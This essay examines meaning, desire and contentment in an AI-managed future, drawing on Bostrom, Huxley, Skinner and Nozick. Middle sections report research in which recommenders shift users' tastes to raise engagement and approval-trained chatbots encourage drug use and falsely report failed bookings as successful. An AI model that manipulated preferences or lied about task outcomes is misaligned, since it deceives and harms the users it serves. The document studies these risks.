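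Under deep redundancy, leisure loses its practical purpose too. People run partly to stay fit, but tiny robots could condition their muscles while they sleep. They study partly to know things, but AI could write the knowledge directly into their brains. They would have little practical reason to shop for clothes if a machine knew their taste better than they did. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes an uncomfortable example from Bostrom, in which AI makes such a good parent that you would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". A few things keep their purpose, such as a child's drawing for its parents.

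According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom claims that many activities people think they value for their own sake have a large practical component, and lose much of their appeal without it. Some keen runners would surely still run without a practical reason.

In the most advanced version, which Bostrom calls a plastic utopia, people can also redesign their own bodies and minds. Anyone could switch off boredom. But people could also have the satisfaction of finishing a marathon without running one, and might turn into what he calls "pleasure blobs". The question then becomes whether people who can feel as fulfilled as they like have anything to feel fulfilled about. The same worry underlies the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment.

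Bostrom's answer is a series of five values, each added to make up for what the earlier ones lack. In the Clearer Thinking interview he begins with pleasure, which he thinks intellectuals dismiss too easily and which may be the most important. He then adds "experience texture", so that people take pleasure in something worth attending to, such as beauty or a deep truth. Next come activities worth doing for their own sake, and then artificial purpose, where people set themselves an arbitrary goal and restrict how they may reach it, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole.

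The fifth source is other people. Suppose Ann cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to write the speech for his wedding herself. This gives Ann something to do that no machine can do for her, because a machine's speech, however good, is not what Ben asked for. Traditions can work the same way, since a community that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping up the tradition.

This is the most promising of the five for people who want to be needed, because Ben does need Ann. It depends on people continuing to care who did a thing, and Bostrom wonders whether a generation that grows up with charming AI companions will still prefer human company. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds the deliberate versions a little gimmicky, such as pledging to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a reason to climb it.

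Hammerton's main criticism is that Bostrom stops too early. The book suggests that pleasure and beauty could make up for a shortage of meaning, but it gives no method for weighing one against the other, so nobody can say whether the trade is a good one. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a solved world could no longer do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough, and offers a theory of meaning to support this. Hammerton accepts that the theory is plausible but objects that Bostrom does not defend it against rivals such as Metz's. He also thinks many readers will see the problem as remote, and that the book does too little to persuade them otherwise.

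In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects instead that people in such a future would not share the values of a present-day Western academic. Bostrom has little to offer someone who cares mainly about honour, conquest or having countless descendants.

### Games and the climber who refuses the helicopter

*The Grasshopper* (1978), by the philosopher Bernard Suits, is a well-known forerunner of the idea of artificial purpose. The book is a dialogue whose hero, the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, would rather die than give up play for work. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and players accept them because there would be no game without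 them.

Suits imagines a utopia where machines supply everything and all scientific questions have been answered. Some people still want to build houses or do research. Since they could have the house or the answer at once, they are choosing an inefficient method for the sake of the activity, which makes them players of a game. Suits concludes that games are what would make such a life worth living.

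In *The Grasshopper*, Bernard Suits was unsure that people could bear to know that their lives were only games. At the end of the book, the grasshopper has a vision in which the inhabitants of Utopia decide that a life of games is worthless. They convince themselves that houses built by hand are better and that solved problems need solving again, and finally they ban the computers.

A climber might spend days climbing to a summit that she could reach by helicopter in minutes. Her goal is to stand on the summit, and her rule is that she must get there with her own hands and feet. Helicopters have not ruined mountaineering, and a machine that could teleport her to the top would not ruin it either, as long as she was free to refuse.

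If a machine built the mountain, that alone should not matter much to a climber, because people already enjoy indoor walls where somebody else has chosen every hold. What the machine does during the climb matters more. Suppose she gets up a fixed wall three times in ten at first and, because she practises, six times in ten a year later. If the machine instead enlarges the holds whenever she tires, she will succeed every time whether she practises or not, though she may feel just as proud.

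Suits's definition also requires the attempt to be voluntary. A designer that sets good climbs and lets people choose whether to attempt them meets this condition easily. It is less clear whether a manager that gives people a taste for climbing to keep them occupied also meets it.

Some climbers would want real danger too. Astral Codex Ten discusses a brief suggestion in Bostrom's book for zones where the machines would not rescue people. Someone would have to decide whether to save a climber who chose such a zone but now lies in a crevasse begging for help. Ignoring such calls would let people die for the sake of a game, but answering them would remove the danger the climbers wanted.

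Astral Codex Ten also doubts that sport would survive perfect prediction. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much they would ever lift, a weightlifting contest would have no suspense. This would be a serious problem for spectators and for anyone who competes to find out who is best, but less so for a climber, who may still want to climb even when almost certain of reaching the summit.

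### Danaher's two utopias

The Irish philosopher John Danaher builds on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He would be glad to see most paid work disappear, but he worries about automation in the rest of life, because it may make people passive and break the link between what they do and what happens in the world. If machines make all the discoveries, for example, people lose science as a source of achievement, though they still benefit from it.

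One of Danaher's proposals is a cyborg utopia, in which people upgrade themselves with implants and other technology to keep up with the machines. Humans have succeeded as a species by being clever, and the upgrades would let them go on doing so. The other proposal is a virtual utopia, in which people give up that way of succeeding and put their energy into games and similar pursuits. Danaher calls an activity virtual when little outside it depends on the result, so a chess club would qualify without any headsets, even though the players' skills and friendships are real.

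Danaher sees the appeal of the cyborg utopia, which keeps much of what people value today and could open up new places to explore, including space. He still prefers the virtual one. The technology for upgrading people is uncertain and may be a long way off. If it worked, enhanced people might go back to competing for jobs, which would prolong the system he wants to end. A virtual utopia could begin with things people already know how to do, and different groups could create very different worlds and move between them.

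Games already give many people skill, friendship and something to care about, so it is partly a matter of taste whether a life spent playing them is trivial. A more serious problem is that someone or something else would make every decision with real consequences, including whether the games continue, even if the players were happy.

### Cowen's opposite worry

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people will lack rest long before they lack purpose. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicts a "surfeit of meaning" for quite a long time, because powerful AI will force people to rebuild practically every institution, from think tanks and film studios to governments. He calls this the most ambitious task humanity has ever taken on. The United States needed about 40 years to make the best use of electricity, and Cowen expects AI to take less time, but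 much more than a year or two.

Cowen argues that, for now, AI gives people a reason to work harder. Those who learn to use it early will earn more later, and an 18-year-old who puts it off until 23 will be years behind. He points out that people already take much of their leisure as a long retirement rather than as the short working week that Keynes expected, and he thinks AI will exaggerate this pattern.

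Cowen and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because Bostrom describes a world in which the rebuilding is over. Cowen allows that in some very distant future people may have little to do but play the flute and pet sheep. Both also expect people to keep valuing things for their human origin. Cowen's example is a Taylor Swift love song, which means more to listeners because a woman who has been in love is singing it.

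Cowen's forecast for the coming decades rests mainly on his own increasingly full diary and on the enthusiasts he meets. It also assumes that AI will not cause mass unemployment, which Amodei thinks it might. Even on Cowen's account, meaning would be unevenly spread. He suggests that perhaps two-thirds of the well-paid professionals who got ahead by following the rules could lose their position within 25 years, though he expects them to find other, lower-paid work. He often seems to use "meaning" for drama and high stakes, but people can live through dramatic times without playing a part in them. A graduate who cannot find a first job because of AI, for example, would already have plenty of free time but no role in rebuilding institutions.

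## Desire: how a system can shape what people want

A manager that cannot give people the jobs or the importance they want can try to change what they want instead. In *Brave New World*, Huxley describes a state that deliberately does this to everybody, starting before birth. A program that learns from people's reactions could end up doing something similar without anyone planning it, and researchers have produced this result in simulations. It is much less clear how well this would work on real people.

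### Huxley's method

In *Brave New World*, the world state grows people in bottles and decides in advance which of five castes each will join. According to The New Atlantis' *Brave New World at 75*, Alphas and Betas, the two highest castes, each come from their own egg, while technicians split a lower-caste egg into as many as 96 identical embryos. They then fit the embryos to their future work. Lower castes get less oxygen, which stunts their intelligence. Embryos meant for work in the tropics go through cold tunnels where X-rays make them uncomfortable, so they dislike cold for life. The director of the hatchery says the secret of happiness is "liking what you've got to do".

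Conditioning continues in the nursery, where nurses set out picture books and roses in front of eight-month-old Deltas, a low caste. When the babies touch them, sirens go off and the floor gives the babies electric shocks. After about 200 repetitions, they will avoid books and flowers for the rest of their lives. The state includes the roses for an economic reason. It used to teach the lower castes to love flowers so that they would pay to travel to the countryside, but people who love nature buy very little once they are there. It now teaches them to hate the countryside but love country sports, for which they have to buy both transport and equipment.

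The New Atlantis compares these scenes in Huxley to real experiments by John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, who wanted psychologists to study responses to stimuli and ignore inner states of mind. Watson used loud noises to make people afraid of arbitrary things. He also boasted that he could turn any infant into a doctor or a thief regardless of its talents, though he later admitted exaggerating.

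The third stage is sleep-teaching. The state first tried it for facts, but a boy who could recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa could not say which river was the longest. The state therefore uses sleep-teaching only for attitudes, which children can absorb without understanding them. Beta children hear that they are glad to be Betas because Alphas work too hard and the lower castes are stupid. They hear this 120 times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months.

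Adults have constant entertainment, including casual sex, elaborate ball games and the "feelies", films that the audience can also feel. They are rarely alone for long enough to think. Soma removes any remaining unhappiness, and the police spray it over a crowd when a riot breaks out. Still, the method fails with a few Alphas, whom the state sends to islands.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell reviewed the novel and tried to work out why it disgusted him. According to The New Atlantis, he concluded that we are shocked by the idea of moulding people scientifically "more, I think, than we ought to be". Ordinary children also get their tastes from accidents, pleasure and pain, and moral lessons they did not choose, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks a desire is a person's own only if nobody influenced it. But most parents hope their children will eventually be able to question what they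 learned, whereas Huxley's state keeps Deltas away from books partly because they might read something that undoes their conditioning.

### What Huxley thought in 1958

In the essays of *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), Huxley wrote that the predictions in his novel, set some six centuries in the future, were coming true much sooner than he had expected. He discussed techniques that already existed, such as advertising, the brainwashing of prisoners and the new tranquillisers. He admitted that no real drug did everything soma did, but thought that several drugs together came fairly close. He reported that researchers doubted people could learn facts while asleep, but he thought that suggestions might work on light sleepers.

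He had also changed his mind about who would be responsible. The novel has ten World Controllers, who understand and defend the system. In 1958, Huxley put more of the blame on impersonal forces, especially population growth and the increasing size of organisations. He thought defenders of a free press had worried about lies and censorship and overlooked people's "almost infinite appetite for distractions". His remedies included teaching children to recognise propaganda and breaking up large concentrations of power.

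The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Huxley, Aldous* is scathing about the essays because they treat the novel as a set of predictions and abandon its picture of citizens made on an assembly line. That may be fair as literary criticism, but the essays are probably more useful than the novel for thinking about AI, because they allow for a system that changes what people want without having been built to.

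### *Walden Two* and Twin Oaks

Skinner also believed that behaviour could be engineered, and thought that people should start doing so. His novel *Walden Two* (1948) is set in a rural community of about a thousand people, whose founder, Frazier, shows a group of visitors around. Frazier thinks that punishment works badly and breeds resentment, so the community relies on reward. Adults work about four hours a day to earn the labour credits they owe. Unpleasant jobs earn more credits an hour, so someone who cleans the sewers gets more free time.

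The community raises its children together and teaches them self-control through exercises that gradually become harder. Children who come back hungry from a long walk have to stand in front of their soup for five minutes before they eat. Later, a coin toss decides which of them may sit down first. Unelected Planners serve limited terms, live like everyone else and change any practice that does not work. Frazier says that the members are "doing what they want to do, not what they are forced to do", and so have nothing to revolt against. In Yevgeny Zamyatin's earlier Russian novel *We*, the state deals with revolt more crudely, through an operation that destroys the part of the brain responsible for imagination.

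The planners in *Walden Two* mean well and their methods succeed because Skinner wrote the novel that way. Twin Oaks, a community in Virginia, was a partial test of his ideas. Eight people founded it in 1967 and adopted the novel's planners, labour credits and shared property. Behaviourism lost its importance there within a few years. Members at first gave extra credits for unpopular jobs, as in the novel, but later counted every hour equally. They also gave themselves the power to overrule the planners. For a time they raised children communally, then went back to leaving most of the childcare to parents.

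About a hundred people live at Twin Oaks today, and the labour system still works in a simplified form, which can reasonably impress an admirer of Skinner. But the surviving practices are mostly about sharing work and money, and the members dropped most of the practices meant to shape their desires. Twin Oaks is also weak evidence of whether Skinner's method would have worked, because most members arrived as adults with wants they had formed elsewhere, and anyone who disliked the place could leave, as many did.

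### How a program can do it without a plan

A recommender system is a program that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees. Suppose it gets a score each day for how satisfied its user is, and learns by trial and error to make the total as high as possible. It can raise the total by finding things the user already likes or, if its choices also affect the user's tastes, by making the user easier to please. The program may learn either method. It needs no concept of taste or manipulation to learn the second, and its designers may never have considered that it could.

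Let θ₁ be the user's tastes on the first day and a₁ the program's action that day, with θ₂ and a₂ for the second day, and so on. Let R(a, θ) be how much someone with tastes θ likes action a. The program maximises R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … over all the days it plans for. Each day's tastes depend partly on what the program did the day before, so the program has some control over the standard by which the user judges it.

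In an example with invented figures, a system can follow one of two ten-day plans. One serves the user's present wants. The other spends three days on material the user doesn't much like, which gradually makes their tastes easier to satisfy.

| Plan | Days 1–3 | Days 4–10 | Total by the tastes of each day | Total by the original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve present wants | 6 a day | 6 a day | 60 | 60 |
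| Change the tastes first | 2 a day | 9 a day | 69 | 27 |

The program picks the second plan because it scores 69 and the first scores 60. Judged by the user's original tastes, the last seven days of the second plan are worth only 3 each and its total is 27, so the first plan would have been much better. But by day ten the user is happier than ever and gives the program the highest rating.

Which plan earns more also depends on the length of time. Both plans would earn 42 over seven days, and the first would earn more over any shorter period. A program that looked only one day ahead would never start the second plan.

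The same figures could describe a good music teacher's effect on a pupil who likes only pop songs. The pupil might find string quartets dull for three days and enjoy them enormously for the next seven, though their earlier self would have hated all ten days. Whether this is education or manipulation depends on facts not in the table, such as whether the pupil agreed to it and could later go back to pop songs.

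### Recommenders in simulation

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested how recommenders change people's preferences, using simulated users whose tastes they could read directly. They compared a recommender that tries to please the user now with one that maximises engagement over a longer period. They also trained a long-term recommender with a penalty for changing users' preferences. It was scored partly on how much users would have liked its choices if they still had their original tastes, and how much they would have liked them if their tastes had developed from seeing random items.

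| Recommender | Engagement by the tastes of the time | Engagement by the original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender shifted users' tastes towards a single region, where their choices were more predictable and their engagement was higher. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less far.

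The penalty worked, which is unsurprising because the program was trained to improve the measure used to judge it. The penalty also reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, which a company that sells advertising might not accept. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation that rewarded changing people's tastes. They showed that a program will find such an opportunity, but not how often real platforms offer it. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice.

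Real platforms train their recommenders on the kind of score that creates the problem. Around 2011 to 2012, YouTube switched its main target from clicks to watch time, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that learns directly from its users' reactions. This raised time spent in the app by about 0.3% and watch time by about 0.6%. The engineers preferred users' reactions to an artificial score because the reactions "directly reflect real user preferences".

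That assumption is disputed. As *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out, someone who keeps choosing the same kind of content may have liked it all along, or may like it because of what they saw earlier. Watch time is the same in both cases. The effect of earlier content does not always escalate, because people have other influences in their lives.

### Which version of a person should count

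This may be hard to fix by choosing a better score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible scores and finds serious problems with all of them.

In one example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first time it shows him conspiracy material, he hates it, and the system loses 100 points. After that he wants more, and the system gains 100 points at every step. It breaks even at the second step and is ahead from the third, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

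The system could use Bob's original tastes as its standard instead. This protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he already believes in them, the system will try to keep him believing and pull him back if he begins to have doubts. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar worry about assistants that closely follow a user's past preferences while the user and society change. Original wants can also be mistaken. Derek, another example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system based on his first ambition would push him into that life and keep him there even though it made him miserable.

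Asking people at the end gives the system even more freedom to shape what they want, because their earlier objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. Planning only one step ahead removes some bad incentives but leaves others, such as the incentive to show clickbait, which gets attention at first but later loses the user's trust.

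The strictest options forbid any influence, or allow it only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI at all. In many of the examples, only a system that does nothing passes. That would rule out a lot of teaching and therapy, which people seek because they want to change.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a correct answer, but they suggest that AI systems might learn to make acceptable compromises, as people do without a theory when they help friends whose wants are changing. However, a friend is only one of many influences on a person, whereas a manager that got the compromise wrong could do so for a whole population.

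Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that alignment should mainly govern how AI changes people's wants, since some change is unavoidable. They distinguish passing urges from goals, identity and lasting values, all of which can conflict. In their view, an AI system should protect people from manipulation and leave them with values they would endorse on reflection. This standard is close to what critics of managed life mean by autonomy. It would be hard to enforce, because a system that can influence people's values can probably also influence what they endorse on reflection.

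Societies already shape wants on purpose, for example when schools teach fairness or health campaigns discourage smoking. People also come to prefer things simply by choosing them, particularly when they had no strong preference before. So a manager that only decided which option people tried first might have some effect on what they liked afterwards.

### Chatbots that train on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied chatbots instead of recommenders. They took a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about temptations such as drugs, and some approved when it encouraged them to give in. In another, the chatbot had to book a trip,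 but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see.

Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that bookings had succeeded when they had not. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice, it learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and sensible answers to almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, so a developer who relied on them could easily have missed this behavior.

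Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the total. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking users out of their trips to avoid mentioning the error.

The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before it answered, and it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The training had rewarded approval and never well-being, even though this reasoning sounds paternalistic. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answers, so it is weak evidence of any intention. Still, it would be a mistake to trust a manager because its explanations sound caring.

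The users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose the settings because they expected trouble in them. The model mostly exploited weaknesses these users already had rather than giving them new tastes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training on approval can produce flattery and deceit than that it can produce the slow change in Bob.

A milder version has since happened outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users and journalists noticed quickly, partly because the change affected so many people at once, whereas the selective behaviour of Williams's model would have been much harder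 to spot.

Companies have continued to train for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators provided the main training signal, and Meta selected examples partly by predicting whether people would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. Seven of the eight models it released raised engagement, and the best raised the depth of engagement by 19.4%. Each test lasted seven days. In the invented example above, a seven-day test would have found no difference between serving the user's tastes and changing them.

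Longer tests could also work in people's favour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that developers usually collect preferences after a single interaction, when chatbots that seek a relationship with the user are most attractive. Over time, people grew to like more businesslike models. A company that waited a month before asking users what they prefer might build a different product.

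### How far AI can persuade people

Changing someone's mind by argument is a more direct way to influence what they want, and AI has become very good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade strangers of a position on a British political issue. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Compared with a neutral conversation, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

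The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across all groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were bad at telling them apart.

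The effect extended to money. People who had talked to an AI about Save the Children gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had talked about something else. Professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence. A separate study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), found that leading chatbots were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

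Most of the change faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of AI on their political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A manager that relied on argument would therefore have to keep persuading people to maintain the effect.

The system would also have to get people to listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. After a month, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about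 basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point shift could easily be chance. One reason the covert effect was so small is that the subject seldom came up. Even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the covert group never saw a mention of basic income. Those who did usually got a sentence or two in the middle of a conversation about something else.

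Rarity does not fully explain why the covert arguments had so little effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that people who received at least one moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. These results are weak evidence against Huxley's sleep-teaching, because people in the covert group heard about basic income in two or three conversations on average, whereas a Beta child hears the same lesson more than 40,000 times.

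The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, before it could fade, which makes it look larger by comparison. To check for this, they looked at people whose chatbot had a chance to raise the subject within a day of the final survey. The covert effect was larger in that group, at 0.099, but still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried this would therefore risk losing customers to a competitor, and outsiders could catch it by comparing the chatbot's answers over time. Neither protection would help much if one system supplied nearly everything and nobody outside could inspect it.

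The instructions in this experiment were deliberately mild, and the participants knew they were in a study. A determined manager could train its chatbots specifically to persuade, or work on many subjects at once. It could also avoid argument, as Huxley's state mostly does, and start with children or control what people get to try. No experiment has tested those methods with modern AI over several years, and an ethics committee would be very unlikely to allow one.

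## Contentment: whether happy people show that the arrangement is good

Suppose a manager has fitted people's wants to what it can supply. The people are healthy and cheerful, and they say they would not change anything. Critics have to explain what could still be wrong, and defenders have to explain why people's approval should count when the manager produced it. In *Brave New World*, Huxley has Mustapha Mond defend such a society and a young man called the Savage criticize it. Philosophers have since tried to settle parts of the dispute with thought experiments and surveys.

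### Mond and the Savage

John, the Savage, grew up on a reservation in New Mexico, where the world state had left his mother behind. He got most of his education from a volume of Shakespeare. After his mother dies in London in a soma dream, he starts a riot by throwing a crowd's soma ration out of a window, and the police bring him to Mond.

Mond defends the arrangement by saying that the world is stable and people are happy because they never want what they can't get. He admits that this requires sacrifices in art and science. Tragedies need people who suffer from forbidden love or divided loyalty, so nobody in London would understand *Othello*. A scientific discovery could upset the arrangement, so the state limits science to immediate practical problems. Mond calls truth "a menace" in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes.

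Mond thinks religion has lost its purpose. He reads aloud from Cardinal Newman and the French philosopher Maine de Biran, who both believed that people turn to God as age takes away their strength and pleasures. His citizens stay young and prosperous until they die, so they have no losses for God to make up for. Mond also calls nobility and heroism "symptoms of political inefficiency", since people need them only where there are wars to fight or temptations to resist. His citizens can take two or three tablets to gain the patience that once required years of moral training.

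The Savage objects with *King Lear*, in which the villain Edmund is punished for his crimes. Mond replies that a modern Edmund would be sitting in an armchair with his arm round a girl, watching the feelies. The Savage suggests that this may be Edmund's punishment, and that his pleasures have degraded him. "Degrade him from what position?" asks Mond. By the standards of the world state, Edmund is a perfect citizen. The Savage answers with a line from *Troilus and Cressida*, which says that a thing can be precious in itself and not only because somebody prizes it. Mond says that this is going rather far, and they drop the subject. Most of the later philosophy depends on whether the Savage is right about this.

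Mond and the Savage then discuss danger, which Mond agrees is good for people. Everyone therefore has a compulsory monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenalin and has all the benefits of fear and rage without the inconveniences. The Savage likes the inconveniences. He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin, and when Mond tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, he agrees. Mond lists what comes with that right, including cancer, hunger, lice, typhoid and constant fear of tomorrow, and the Savage claims all of it.

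People who read novels for pleasure probably underrate Mond. For most of history, most people lived with lice and typhoid and never saw a tragedy performed. The economist Henry Hazlitt, in a review that The New Atlantis quotes, granted that an ideal state might need a little suffering and irrationality, but said the world had always had too much of both. Mond also knows what he has given up. He was a gifted physicist, he keeps the banned books in a safe, and he chose to help govern when he could have gone to an island and continued his research. John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both, and Mond is one of the few people in London who have.

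Bertrand Russell wrote that he could think at moments that Huxley's world would be an improvement on ours, but could never feel it. One reason he gave was that "we do not value happiness as much as we sometimes think we do".

Mond's weakest claim is that people must accept the whole arrangement or none of it. Countries that have nearly eliminated typhoid still stage *King Lear*. Huxley came to regret giving the Savage so narrow a choice, which he described in 1946 as "insanity on the one hand and lunacy on the other". Mond's evidence that nothing in between can last is an experiment in which the state settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas. None of them wanted to do the dull jobs, civil war broke out within six years, and 19,000 had died before the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. But Huxley invented this experiment too, and the state had bred its subjects for work at the top.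 A manager with capable machines would not need people to do the dull jobs, and so would not need castes, but it might still see upsetting books as a threat.

### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how good a life is for the person living it, as distinct from how admirable or useful it is. Most defend one of three accounts of well-being, which differ on how good life is for someone like a Delta factory hand who enjoys his work, hates books and spends his weekends on soma.

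Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter, so they would say the Delta has an excellent life. They would count the electric shocks he got as a baby against it, but the shocks are minor compared with decades of contentment.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes desire theorists as holding that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The Delta's life also goes well by this standard, because the state made his wants to match it. Some desire theorists try to avoid this result by counting only what a person would want if well informed. But a well-read, reflective Delta would be so different from the actual one that his wishes may be a poor guide to what is good for the actual Delta. Others distinguish being truly attracted to something from merely being disposed to pursue it. On that view, soma might not count if the Delta took it only from habit, but the country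 sports he loves still would.

Defenders of an objective list hold that some things are good for people whether they want them or not. Their lists usually include knowledge, friendship, achievement, autonomy and pleasure. The Delta has little besides pleasure and company, so on this view his life is poor despite his good mood. The difficulty is that somebody has to write the list, and a manager that was sure of its own list could use it to justify almost any amount of paternalism.

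A hedonist would consider the Delta's contentment almost enough to show that the arrangement is good, as would a desire theorist who counts desires regardless of how they were formed. An objective list theorist would count contentment as one of several goods.

### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick devised the best-known argument against judging an arrangement solely by how people feel. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagines scientists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose your next two years of experiences from a large library, and once inside, you believe they are real. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out.

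Nozick thinks most of us would refuse, and gives three reasons. We want to do things, not just feel that we have done them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank isn't brave, kind or anything else. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Nozick then adds machines to supply what was missing. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any effect in the world that you would have produced. He finds these no better, because he is most disturbed by the idea of machines living our lives for us.

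In a 1989 version, Nozick describes a man who is happy because he believes that critics admire his work and that his family loves him. In fact, the critics secretly laugh at him, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few parents would wish such a life on a child, even if the child never found out. Nozick holds that a connection with reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we are after "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to".

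The Delta really does play his games, and his colleagues really are cheerful, so he has more contact with reality than Nozick's dreamer floating in a tank. Nozick's worry about what sort of person one becomes applies to the Delta better than the worry about losing contact with reality. If Nozick is right, the Delta's contentment cannot prove that his life is good, but showing that it is bad takes a further argument.

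### What people choose when researchers ask them

Nozick relied on his readers' reactions, and researchers have since tested them. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question. He asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine that a stranger comes to the door, tells them their whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug them. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, some students were told nothing about their real life, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

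Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students either Nozick's scenario or a story about a stranger named Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all of his best experiences, and must now choose permanently between the machine and real life. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, recruited people online and changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked American adults about entering a machine themselves, and told a second group that all their family and friends had already decided to enter their own machines.

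| Survey | The choice | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an unknown life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, students | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 84% |
| Weijers, students | Best life for Boris, who is happier in the machine | about 80 | 45% |
| Rowland | Best life for Boris, who is equally happy in both | 81 | 90% |
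| Weijers, adults | Enter a machine alone | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers, adults | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard's groups were so small that one student shifts the result by four percentage points. Writers sometimes quote only his 13% figure, which mostly shows that people dislike prison. The Monaco result is more interesting, because half of the students turned down a richer life that was also real. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are.

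Another explanation is that they would lose everyone they know by unplugging. The last two rows of the table support this. Weijers told both groups to ignore the effects on their families, yet many more people were willing to enter the machine once their families had gone. Some of what looks like attachment to reality may therefore be attachment to particular people.

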